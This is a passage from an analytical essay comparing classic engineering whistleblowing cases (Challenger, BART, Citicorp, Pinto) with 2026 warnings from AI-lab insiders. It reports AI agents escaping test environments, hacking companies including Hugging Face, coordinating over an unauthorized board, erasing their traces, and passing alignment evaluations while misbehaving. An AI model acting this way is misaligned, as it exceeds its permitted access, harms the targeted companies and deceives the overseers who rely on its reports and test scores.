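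*Whistle-blowing, Criticism and Harassment* (2015), from AOM, an association of management scholars, distinguishes exposing hidden misconduct from criticizing what everyone can see. Its example is Julius Caesar's murder, which needed no whistleblower because Brutus committed it in public. By this distinction, much of Coxon's post would not count as whistleblowing, because the race between AI companies is just as public. The private fears he attributed to senior colleagues were less public, and that part of his post fits both theories better than his forecast does.

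#### A disclosure that would change nothing

If an employee is sure that nobody will act on her disclosure, she has no duty to make it under De George's theory but may still have one under Davis's. *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?* (2020), a review of recent books on the subject, treats this belief as one of the main reasons for staying silent, since a whistleblower can lose a great deal without bringing about significant change.

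Bouville judges whistleblowing by its outcome. If it achieves nothing, he thinks it was either the wrong decision or a right one "that nobody would want to make". He points out that people envy the whistleblower who prevents a disaster and pity the one who loses her job over a product that proves safe, although neither controls how things turn out. This is a fair description of how people react, but it is not much use to an employee deciding beforehand, who can only act on the chances as they appear to her.

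De George's condition has a different weakness. It considers employees one at a time, but several people may each reasonably expect to achieve nothing alone even though they would succeed together. When Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Coxon, the three statements together probably attracted more attention than any one would have alone. An employee who asks only what her own disclosure will accomplish will usually underestimate its effect, because she leaves out the people it may encourage.

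De George's theory can also excuse silence when Davis's theory gives a reason to speak. A Ford engineer who saw the federal regulator reject the 1974 request for a Pinto recall could reasonably have concluded that speaking was pointless, and De George's theory would have excused him. But the regulator acted three years later, after Mark Dowie's article. Davis's theory would have given the engineer a reason to speak in 1974 if his own work had helped put the car on the road.

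## Why some warnings were heeded and others were not

De George argued that the duty to go public depends partly on whether a warning is likely to work. The table compares the six cases on factors that could have determined whether their warnings worked.

| Case | Warner's authority | Who had to prove what | Remedy and cost | Deadline | How far the warning went | Cost to the warner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
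| BART | Employees with no say over the design | The engineers had to convince the board | Better oversight; later a $1.3 million backup | The opening date | Board, press, later the legislature | Fired |
| Challenger | Advisers whom executives could overrule | The engineers had to show that the joint would fail | Waiting for warmer weather | Launch the next morning | NASA's booster managers, not the launch officials | Boisjoly sidelined; McDonald demoted, then put in charge of the redesign |
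| Citicorp | Head of the engineering firm | The client accepted his calculations | $4.3 million, by LeMessurier's account | Hurricane season | Owner and city, not the tenants | $2 million from his insurers |
| Pinto | An executive and a design engineer | The victims had to show a defect | $2.35 to $15.30 per car | The production schedule | Senior managers; later a court, a magazine and the regulator | Copp forced out, by his account; Camps demoted |
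| Anthropic | A researcher four months into his job | Disputed | Slowing down, which rivals would have to match | None fixed | The public and Congress | Unvested shares |
| OpenAI | Safety researchers | Neither side has published its evidence | Clear rules on outside contacts; little cost | None | OpenAI's safety committees and the public | Fired before the letter |

### Who could act without permission

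LeMessurier headed the firm that had made the mistake and did the calculations himself, so no superior could order him to drop the matter. He still needed Citicorp to pay for the welding, but the bank stood to lose its tower if he was right. Its chairman came to his office on the day he reported the flaw and backed the repair.

In the other classic cases, the warners had to persuade someone with a schedule or a budget to defend. BART's first line opened almost three years late, and when the directors heard the engineers' criticisms in February 1972, they sided with the managers who were trying to open it. Thiokol's executives made their decision while their main customer waited on a muted telephone line. At Ford's product review in April 1971, managers knew that delaying a better-protected fuel tank for two years would save the company money. These managers did not have to be callous to resist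 a warning, because heeding it would have meant justifying the delay or the expense to someone else.

Deadlines also encouraged action at Citicorp and discouraged it at BART and NASA. Each week of hurricane season left the Citicorp tower exposed, so the repairs were urgent. At BART and NASA, heeding the warning meant missing a scheduled opening or launch.

The price of the fix mattered less than one might expect. Ford could have put the $2.35 shield on all 3.15 million Pintos for about $7.4 million, less than twice what Citicorp spent fixing a single building.

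Having the authority to act on a warning does not ensure that someone will. Lund, as Thiokol's vice president for engineering, could have held out against the launch but gave way. Gioia had a vote on recalls at Ford and voted against one. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and agrees with much of what Coxon wrote, but he believes other companies would carry on without him.

An employer can also heed a warning and still punish the person who gave it. United States Steel withdrew the pipe that George Geary had complained about and then fired him. BART fired the engineers who had criticized its train control and later paid to fix it.

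### Where the warnings stopped

NASA had a channel for late warnings before the Challenger launch. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, describes four levels of approval, from lowest to highest: contractors, who certified their own hardware; project managers such as Mulloy and Reinartz; Aldrich's program office; and NASA headquarters. Senior officials encouraged people to report new problems right up to launch.

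At 2 p.m. on January 27, the mission management team met to discuss the cold. Its members worried about frozen drains, the emergency showers and the fire-suppression system, and decided to switch on heaters in the orbiter. Nobody mentioned the O-rings. They all agreed to review the situation and call if a problem came up. About half an hour later, Ebeling gathered his engineers in Utah.

Their warning went up one level that evening and no further. When a member of the commission asked Reinartz whether he was the one who decided not to take it to Aldrich, he answered, "That is correct, sir." The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials above him would have launched if they had known all the facts. Those officials also did not clearly understand a separate warning from Rockwell, which built the orbiter, that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to launch.

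BART's engineers got their warning to the agency's leaders, who rejected it before any independent expert had examined it. An independent panel of engineers did not examine the train control until January 1973, ten months after BART fired the engineers who had raised the warning. At Citicorp, the insurers' lawyers quickly brought in Leslie Robertson, who had no stake in the original design. Citicorp was the only classic case in which an independent expert reviewed the warning before anyone decided what to do.

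Reaching a huge audience was not enough for Coxon, because none of his readers had the power to slow down both companies and most could not judge whether he was right.

### What the paramountcy clause leaves open

The rule that engineers must hold public safety paramount does not specify who should make the final decision. Lund, who was also an engineer, had a vote at Thiokol, but Boisjoly and Thompson did not. Under the companion rule, engineers who are overruled must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Late on the evening of January 27, their employer and NASA's booster managers already knew of the engineers' objections. The next authority was Aldrich, and engineers in Utah would have had to go around both their own company and Marshall to reach him.

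Engineers who all put safety first can disagree about what is safe. At BART, the engineers at PBTB and Westinghouse defended the train control system, and officers of the state engineering society brought ethics charges against the chapter that had criticized it. Engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology now doubt that the winds LeMessurier feared were the dangerous ones. The safety clause gives no procedure for settling such disputes.

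The engineering code of ethics that makes public safety "paramount" does not give a level of risk at which an engineer must object. If Dalal and his colleagues were right, a shuttle launch at 60°F carried about a 2 percent risk of disaster, and an engineer who took "paramount" literally would have opposed that launch too. Boisjoly did not go that far. Tests had shown that the O-ring kept contact in the first 170 milliseconds, and he testified that this was his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", by which he meant conditions for which Thiokol had data. Like the managers, he weighed risk against other things, but he was willing to accept less of it.

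The clause also did little for engineers who had lost their jobs for following it. Robert Bruder telephoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers on February 23, 1972, and BART fired him a week or so later. The engineers' code supported him, but it bound engineers, not BART, and BART's top managers declined to meet the society. Unger found that the society was the only group to show concern for the three engineers, but that it apparently could not do anything effective for them. The protection engineers have gained since then comes mostly from statutes.

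### The case for overruling engineers

Managers sometimes have to overrule engineers. A large project raises more concerns than anyone can resolve before the next deadline. Specialists see the risks in their own part of the project most clearly, and someone has to compare those risks with each other and with the consequences of delay. Engineers who object are sometimes wrong, and if a company stopped work whenever an employee objected, its most cautious employee would have a veto.

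Employers also need to trust that staff who have had their say will accept the decision. OpenAI defended its three dismissals on this ground in the statement that ABC News quotes, arguing that its work depends on "a high degree of trust". The Merit Systems Protection Board, a US agency that hears federal employees' appeals and helps protect whistleblowers, also acknowledged the problem when it urged Congress to seek a "delicate balance" between management's control of the workplace and employees' freedom to report wrongdoing.

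Simple arithmetic helps to show when stopping makes sense. Suppose that going ahead has a probability *p* of ending in disaster, that the disaster would cost *L*, and that stopping would cost *C*. Stopping is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

With the 13 percent estimate for Challenger, postponing the launch was worthwhile unless the delay cost more than about an eighth of the cost of losing the shuttle and its crew. Nobody had that estimate on the night, and the managers could fairly object, as Mulloy did with his remark about launching next April, that the cost of delay, *C*, adds up if every launch attracts a warning. But Thiokol's 53°F limit would not have stopped any of the 24 earlier launches, because 53°F was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, so accepting it would not have committed NASA to stopping for every dissent.

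Mason's group at Thiokol at least heard the engineers before overruling them, so they failed in their judgment and in how they divided the burden of proof. The argument for managers' authority does not cover what Reinartz and Mulloy did afterwards. Nobody told the officials with the final say over the launch that the engineers had objected, so those officials never decided to overrule them. The argument also does not cover the firings at BART, since a board can reject a warning without firing the people who gave it.

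### How often whistleblowers suffer for it

Most of the people who gave warnings in these cases suffered serious consequences, but six well-known cases are weak evidence of what usually happens. Finding that out requires samples that were not chosen for their drama.

The largest surveys on whistleblowing come from the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli have relied on them for much of their research. The Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares two random samples of federal employees, one from 1992 with 13,432 replies and one from 2010 with about 42,000. Among those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report, 36.9 percent in 1992 and 36.2 percent in 2010 said they had suffered reprisal or a threat of it within the past year. On a different question in 2010, 44 percent said nothing had happened to them as a result,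 and 7 percent said management had given them credit.

The 2010 figures give a rough picture of what happens to an ordinary group of 1,000 federal employees:

- About 111 saw illegal or wasteful activity during the year.
- About 72 told someone, though for some that meant only a friend, a relative or a coworker.
- About 31 thought others had identified them as the source.
- About 11 experienced reprisal or a threat.

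About 15 percent of those who told someone about wrongdoing suffered reprisal, assuming that nobody who stayed unidentified did. Famous whistleblowers have nearly always been identified, so they come from the group at greatest risk. They are also unusual in going public, since only 0.6 percent of the federal employees who saw wrongdoing in 2010 told the news media.

Other studies counted different people and found very different rates.

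| People counted | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|
| Federal employees whom others identified as the source of a report, 2010 | 36% suffered reprisal or a threat |
| Private-sector employees who reported misconduct | More than one in three suffered retaliation |
| Whistleblowers whom Rothschild and Miethe interviewed | Two-thirds lost their jobs or had to retire |
| Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds | 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed |

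The second row comes from the Global Business Ethics Survey, as reported in *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*, a National Law Review article by lawyers who represent whistleblowers. The last row comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) and is a share of only about 17 people, all describing their own treatment. The rates rise with the size of the scandal and the visibility of the whistleblower. An AI researcher who goes public about a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is closer to the bottom row than the top one.

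The federal survey reached only people still in government service, so it missed most of those whose agencies had fired them. It also dealt mostly with waste. In 2010, fewer than 5 percent of those who had seen wrongdoing said that the most serious case was a danger to public health or safety. Among the roughly 400 people who reported reprisal, the most common form was being shunned by coworkers or managers (64 percent), and half got a poor performance appraisal.

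Protection from reprisal does not seem to have improved much over time. The Merit Systems Protection Board (1984) found no measurable progress between 1980 and 1983 in shielding employees who reported wrongdoing. A later survey of 14,000 federal employees found that the share who perceived reprisal for whistleblowing had risen from 8.1 percent in 2010 to 14.3 percent in 2016, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*. That survey also asked about reprisals employees had witnessed against others, so its figures are not comparable with the 36 percent.

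### How often they succeed

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposes corporate fraud. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, removed small companies, foreign companies and weak cases, and were left with 216 alleged frauds at American companies. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had exposed it first. Employees had exposed 27, or about 17 percent of the frauds not revealed by the company itself, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Share prices fell by about 20 percent in the two days around an exposure, regardless of who exposed the fraud.

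Employees who expose a fraud can therefore have a large effect, but it is less clear what encourages them to do it. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection against retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had helped. The share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18 to 13 percent after the act, a difference of only a few cases. The researchers suggested that keeping a job does little for someone whose colleagues have turned against them, and nothing if the company goes bankrupt.

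Paying whistleblowers seems to work better. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent elsewhere. The share of frivolous suits was also lower in healthcare than in other industries, which suggests that the rewards had not simply attracted baseless claims.

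Rewards of this kind would have helped few of the people in the six cases, because they depend on recovering money from a fraud. Boisjoly sued Thiokol in the government's name after the accident, but the judge dismissed the case.

The 27 successful employees also don't show how often warnings succeed, because Dyck and his colleagues began with frauds that had come to light, and an employee who warned in vain does not appear in their data. The federal survey suggests that the odds of success matter a great deal to potential whistleblowers. Respondents cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about anything unpleasant that might happen to them, and 97 percent said that a danger to people's lives would be important to their decision.

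### The warnings nobody remembers

The classic cases have the same problem, because a warning usually becomes a case study only if a disaster or lawsuit follows or if it makes a good story. The table shows what tends to happen to other warnings.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers acted on the warning** | A quiet correction that few people hear about | An unnecessary expense, which may never come to light |
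| **Managers ignored the warning** | An accident, an investigation and a case study | Nothing happens, and people forget the warning |

Challenger, BART and the Pinto belong in the bottom left cell. Citicorp belongs in the top row, but engineers still disagree about which column. The Citicorp case would be unknown if Morgenstern had not heard about it at a dinner party some years after the repair.

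An invented example shows how misleading the bottom left cell can be. Suppose a company's engineers give 1,000 warnings, 50 of them about a real danger. Managers act on 40 of those 50, and each of the ten they ignore ends in an accident. A teacher who collects cases from accident reports will find ten in which the engineer was right and the manager was wrong. She may conclude that managers ignore good warnings, although these managers acted on four out of five. She may also conclude that engineers who warn are usually right, although 19 out of 20 of these warnings were mistaken. Real companies may do much worse than this one, but accident reports alone cannot show whether they do.

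The comparison with LeMessurier is also weak because it rests on one example. He is the only one of the classic warners who won a quick and complete response. It is plausible that his authority made the difference, since that would also explain why the others failed, but there may be many junior engineers whose managers listened at once and who never became famous because nothing went wrong.

Credit can be misplaced even in well-documented scandals. Sherron Watkins is widely known as the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Dyck and colleagues instead credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because its reporting had triggered the scandal before she became known.

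Organizations that help whistleblowers also think that disclosure does not always lead to ruin. Government Accountability Project's *Truthtelling in Government* (2020) notes that some employees avoid reprisal by combining their legal rights with press coverage, help from Congress and public support. McDonald's career at Thiokol after the accident fits this description, though few employees can count on members of Congress to threaten their employer's largest contract.

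The two AI cases became known through drama, since no disaster had followed. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, after their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. If an employee had persuaded either company to pause, outsiders would probably never learn the employee's name.

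## How warning about AI differs from warning about a joint or a fuel tank

Someone who admires Roger Boisjoly can still doubt that AI researchers have anything to learn from his example. Boisjoly worried about two rubber rings in a rocket joint, while Jacob Coxon worries about the survival of humanity. Critics of the comparison can point to differences in the evidence, the subject of the warning, the standards, the secrecy, the remedy and the size of the possible harm.

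### Measured damage and forecast damage

Thiokol's engineers had pieces of eroded rubber, photographs of soot and a test showing how slowly cold O-rings sprang back. William LeMessurier had wind-tunnel results and weather records. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems permanently escaping human control, because that has never happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as a car insurer does. She can reason from a trustworthy model, as astronomers partly do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one will occur. Otherwise she can only offer her own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is all anyone has for estimating the probability of extinction by AI.

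In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, AI experts and trained forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median trained forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The more worried AI experts, at 12 percent, gave a probability at least a hundred times higher than the least worried forecasters did. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. By one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster.

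Boisjoly had no proof either, but he was extrapolating from 24 flights with the same kind of joint. Coxon is extrapolating from today's AI systems to ones nobody has built. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably produce a very low estimate of the risk, but the estimate would be for the wrong technology. So the lack of past AI disasters doesn't show that future systems will be safe.

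A better answer to the critics is that AI systems did fail in measurable ways in 2026. The Next Web mentions a version of Anthropic's Mythos model that escaped a controlled test environment in April. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists several later disclosures. After its July announcement about the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reported further safety breaches on September 16. Two days later, Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May.

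Investigators have examined the Hugging Face attack in some detail. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Brad Carson (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their unauthorized board and tried to erase their traces. Carson heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and is campaigning for regulation, but his account relies on reports by OpenAI and outside investigators.

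These incidents resemble the erosion that Thiokol found on early shuttle flights, since both were real damage but not disasters. The engineers knew roughly how much erosion an O-ring could survive, because they had tested rings with rubber missing. Nobody knows how much worse an AI breakout would have to be before people could not contain it. The incidents therefore show that agents can escape, coordinate and hide what they did, but not how likely humanity is to lose control permanently.

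#### Whether "speculative" means "ignore it"

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which calls a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war differently, because more observation is unlikely to tell us whether it will happen. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, as the most speculative risk they discuss.

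*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes this distinction. The group is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, so it has a side in the debate. The group points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 are below 16 percent and a quarter are above 40 percent. It also notes that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a COVID pandemic because forecasts of one relied on unproven assumptions.

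The COVID example is weaker than it looks, since people remember the alarms that proved right. But Citicorp raises a similar difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. By their definition, the danger from corner winds was speculative in 1978, because it might have been zero and research could settle the matter, as engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to do four decades later. LeMessurier was still right to report it at once. Astronomers also didn't wait for certainty before announcing that an asteroid might hit the Earth. If a risk is speculative, that is a reason to investigate it quickly, and perhaps to avoid burdensome measures in the meantime, but not a reason to keep quiet about it.

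### One launch or a whole field

Boisjoly's warning on January 27, 1986, concerned one launch, and he could oppose that launch without taking any view on space travel. Coxon objected to a line of research that several companies and countries are pursuing, and most of what that research has produced so far harms nobody.

But the classic warnings were broader than people remember. By December 1985, Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors altogether. Holger Hjortsvang mainly complained about how BART had organized its entire project. The Pinto's fuel tank endangered the owners of every early Pinto.

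AI development also consists of separate decisions, such as whether to start a training run or let agents work unsupervised. Some of Coxon's later statements concern decisions of this kind. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports his testimony to the New York City Council on October 5. He said his last work at Anthropic was an effort to "automate" himself. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". An auditor could test this claim by sampling recent code and finding out who reviewed it.

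BART's engineers wanted a safe railway and Boisjoly wanted a better joint, but Coxon thinks private companies should not decide on their own whether to build superintelligence at all. His factual claims are worth hearing because he knows more than most people about what the systems can do. But whether the possible benefits justify the risk is a political question, and a pretraining researcher has no more authority on it than anyone else who would bear the consequences.

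### Crash tests and alignment scores

Engineers in the classic cases could compare their product with an agreed measure, such as New York's building code or a federal crash test. AI developers have no agreed level of risk at which they must stop. California's SB 53 sets how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how likely the harm must be before a developer has to act.

But the classic cases also lacked standards for the dangers in question. New York's building code did not cover corner winds, no federal rule covered rear impacts when the Pinto went on sale, and NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature. If a missing standard made a warning illegitimate, most of the famous warnings would be illegitimate too.

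It is harder to say what an AI safety test measures than what a crash test measures, since a fuel tank either leaks in a crash or doesn't. Kokotajlo told the Council that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", and that OpenAI took days to find out what they were doing. He called the field "more like psychology than engineering", because developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part. He concluded that the industry is unusually likely to think it has solved a problem when it has only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

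If Kokotajlo is right, a company can honestly report good test results for a dangerous model. That would make it hard for an employee to meet De George's condition of having documents that would convince an impartial observer. The company's own documents may look reassuring, unlike those at Ford, where the cars leaked in test after test.

The lack of an exact threshold matters less if the risk is very high. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent risk to Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Any aviation standard would forbid building those aircraft. But as Axios notes, "10 percent" can be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Boeing's figure would come from failure rates and engineering analysis, so listeners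 who assume Hubinger's does too will give it too much weight.

Other industries offer standards that don't depend on a precise probability. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes a former OpenAI safety lead who wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". But redundancy helps only if the backup works, and Challenger's secondary O-ring failed.

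### Dangers that the employer announces

People usually think of whistleblowers as revealing what an employer hides. Thiokol withheld its engineers' objections from the public, and Citicorp's bank told its tenants there was no danger. By contrast, Anthropic told investors that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that skeptics have long seen such warnings as a way to make the products seem all-powerful.

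An employer can disclose a general danger and still withhold the important details. In 1986 the public knew that spaceflight was dangerous, but not that Thiokol's engineers had recommended against launching Challenger. Similarly, investors who read about "existential risks" in an AI company's prospectus don't learn what last week's tests found.

Companies also choose when to disclose incidents. The public learned in September that Google's models had hacked three companies in May. Carson argues that companies should have to disclose such incidents, as airlines and banks must, and to preserve the logs. Until disclosure is compulsory, employees may be the only people outside management who know about an incident.

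Another objection is about where Coxon's beliefs came from. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that Coxon belonged to a movement worried about extinction before he joined either company, rather than becoming alarmed by his work as a programmer. He also argues that Coxon timed his resignation for effect with that movement's help. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere and that he is technically able.

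If Goertzel is right, Coxon's forecast is less valuable as inside evidence, because he would have made much the same forecast before he started work. That doesn't affect whether the forecast is true, or his account of his colleagues' private fears, which he could have learned only from them and which Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed for themselves. Boisjoly's warnings are persuasive partly because the evidence changed his mind. He had been willing to let the shuttle fly until the damage of 1985.

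### A remedy that rivals can undo

In the engineering cases, one organization could remove the danger from its own product. NASA could have waited for a warmer day to launch, Citicorp could weld plates over its joints, and Ford could have fitted a $2.35 shield whatever General Motors did. An AI developer that stops may leave the danger in place, because its competitors continue.

When OpenAI researcher Steven Adler announced that he was leaving the company, he described AI labs as being in "a really bad equilibrium" (Fortune, 2025). Even if one lab wants to act responsibly, he said, others can "cut corners to catch up", which pushes all of them to speed up. Coxon found that Anthropic's staff reasoned in much the same way.

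Suppose five companies are building advanced AI, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| What the companies do | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All five continue | 9.6% |
| One stops and the other four continue as before | 7.8% |
| One stops and the other four hurry, raising the chance for each to 2.5% | 9.6% |
| All five slow down, halving the chance for each | 4.9% |

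If one company stops, the benefit is small, and the other companies' reactions can cancel it. An agreement or law that covers all five companies does much more. A warning that can succeed only through an agreement has to reach the public, rival companies and governments, so Coxon had more reason to go public than Boisjoly, who needed to persuade only a few officials.

Someone who warns about AI still has to say what the remedy is. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon never said what people were supposed to do. Within days, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to Millar. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), calls the companies "hostages of one another" and proposes that they copy the nuclear industry, which regulated itself.

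Some remedies need no agreement, such as the pauses in testing after the summer's breakouts. An employee's request for better monitoring of one test is much like a request for a stronger bumper.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that slowing AI should be the main remedy, though they accept that it can buy valuable time. They expect AI to transform society but think that human and organizational change will set the pace. They argue that the AI companies' strongest critics and many AI chief executives make the same mistake of assuming that superintelligence would sweep institutions aside. They want a broad set of defenses and call society's resilience the most neglected. If they are right, much of the remedy lies in hospitals, courts and government agencies, and an AI researcher has no special knowledge of those.

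### Multiplying a guess by an enormous harm

The Pinto's fuel tank killed dozens of people by the regulator's count. The Red Cross thought as many as 200,000 could die if the Citicorp tower fell. Human extinction caused by AI would kill about 8 billion. One can argue that stakes this high justify acting on even a weak warning, because a tiny chance of so much harm can still outweigh the losses from stopping.

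The table uses this calculation to estimate the benefit of three measures for different guesses about the risk of extinction. The figures are all invented. Suppose each life is worth $1 million, so that extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. A year's pause costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk. A less effective pause costs the same but removes only a hundredth. Compulsory incident reporting costs $100 million and removes a thousandth.

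| Guessed chance of extinction | Pause removing a tenth of the risk | Pause removing a hundredth | Reporting removing a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range | $80 trillion, worth it | $8 trillion, worth it | $800 billion, worth it |
| 3%, median AI expert in 2022 | $24 trillion, worth it | $2.4 trillion, worth it | $240 billion, worth it |
| 0.38%, median trained forecaster in 2022 | $3 trillion, worth it | $300 billion, not worth it | $30 billion, worth it |
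| 0.01% | $80 billion, not worth it | $8 billion, not worth it | $800 million, worth it |
| One in a million | $800 million, not worth it | $80 million, not worth it | $8 million, not worth it |

Whether people favor a pause depends on which guess about the risk they accept. People who accept the AI experts' median will favor even the less effective pause, and people who accept the trained forecasters' median will reject it. Neither group can show that the other is wrong. Both sets of estimates date from 2022, before AI agents were attacking real companies, and they cover the period to 2100, while Hubinger's covers a decade. The verdict depends just as heavily on how much a pause would achieve, which is also a guess.

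The size of the possible harm can also outweigh every other consideration. Some people count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, which makes even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction seem to justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. The same reasoning would support drastic action against any danger that is terrible enough and can't be ruled out.

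A pause might also increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful company take the lead. In that case, a higher guess would count against the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. A commenter on their essay replied that anyone who distrusts all such estimates can't be confident about that one either. The commenter is right, and the objection applies equally to people who are sure a pause would help.

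The O-ring decision did not depend on a guess in this way. Suppose a day's delay would have been a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Waiting was then the better choice if the chance of disaster was above 0.1 percent. The later estimate for that morning was at least 13 percent, so even if it was 100 times too high, waiting would still have been the better choice.

Citicorp is a closer comparison, because LeMessurier may have overstated the danger. He calculated that without the damper, a storm strong enough to destroy the tower would occur about once every 16 years, a 6 percent chance each year. Even if his estimate was 100 times too high and the Red Cross's worst-case death toll was ten times too high, the expected toll would still be about 12 deaths a year, compared with a one-time repair cost of $4.3 million. If the tower was sound, as NIST's work on corner winds suggests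 it may have been, the bank spent that money unnecessarily, but its tenants lost nothing.

The repair was therefore a good decision even though the calculation behind it may have been wrong, because it was cheap relative to the harm it might prevent and could hardly make the tower more dangerous. Incident reporting is the AI measure most like the repair, and in the table it remains worthwhile until the guessed probability falls to about one in 80,000. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would help across a wide range of estimates. A pause costs much more and might backfire, so anyone proposing one needs better evidence than LeMessurier needed.

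### Warnings about an incident and warnings about the enterprise

Most of these differences apply to Coxon's claim that the whole enterprise is a gamble, but they apply much less to warnings about a particular incident, practice or broken promise. The table sorts some statements insiders made in autumn 2026 by what could confirm or refute them.

| Statement | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: agents with reasonable alignment scores attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's test scores and logs |
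| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind: Google signed a Pentagon contract without limits on weapons or spying | The contract |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang: OpenAI fired them for putting safety first | OpenAI's policies, messages and treatment of other staff |
| Coxon: staff no longer check AI-written code carefully | Records of code reviews |
| Coxon: humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path | Nothing that exists yet |
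| Hubinger: more than a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade | Nothing that exists yet |

Turner's complaint is close to the classic pattern, in which engineers, like those at BART, send managers a detailed proposal and get no answer. He told the Council that he had sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives who, by Turner's account, never finished evaluating them before Google signed the contract. Turner also told the Council that he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, but his account of the contract does not depend on that estimate.

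Broken commitments suit whistleblowing especially well because the company itself has written the standard that is otherwise missing. Anyone can compare what Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised with what remained after February. An employee who reported that a company was secretly ignoring a commitment it still advertised would be exposing a hidden fact, as Frank Camps tried to do with Ford's windshield tests. Developers can limit this kind of whistleblowing by openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did, and the dispute is then about policy again.

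People who think the classic precedents apply usually rely on specific incidents. Carson says the Hugging Face attack is "not a reason to panic" and uses it to argue for compulsory reporting, guaranteed access for auditors and binding standards for risky internal tests. The three researchers fired by OpenAI asked for something similarly practical, a clear rule on working with outside safety organizations.

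People who reject the comparison usually criticize the forecasts. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), Ioan Marc Jones, who writes for a campaign against AI, complains that Coxon offered no evidence and that journalists repeated round numbers without asking for any. Jones calls this "criti-hype", promotion disguised as self-criticism, and thinks it distracts from everyday harms such as copyright theft. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025), an academic review of the assumptions behind extinction warnings, also argues for moving attention from the worst imaginable outcome to how AI is built into society.

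People were already divided over AI's risks before these cases. When OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff published their "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers would interpret it according to what they already believed, and that doubters would ask for compelling evidence. The letter's request for better channels to raise concerns was modest and didn't depend on any forecast, but readers judged it partly by the forecasts behind it.

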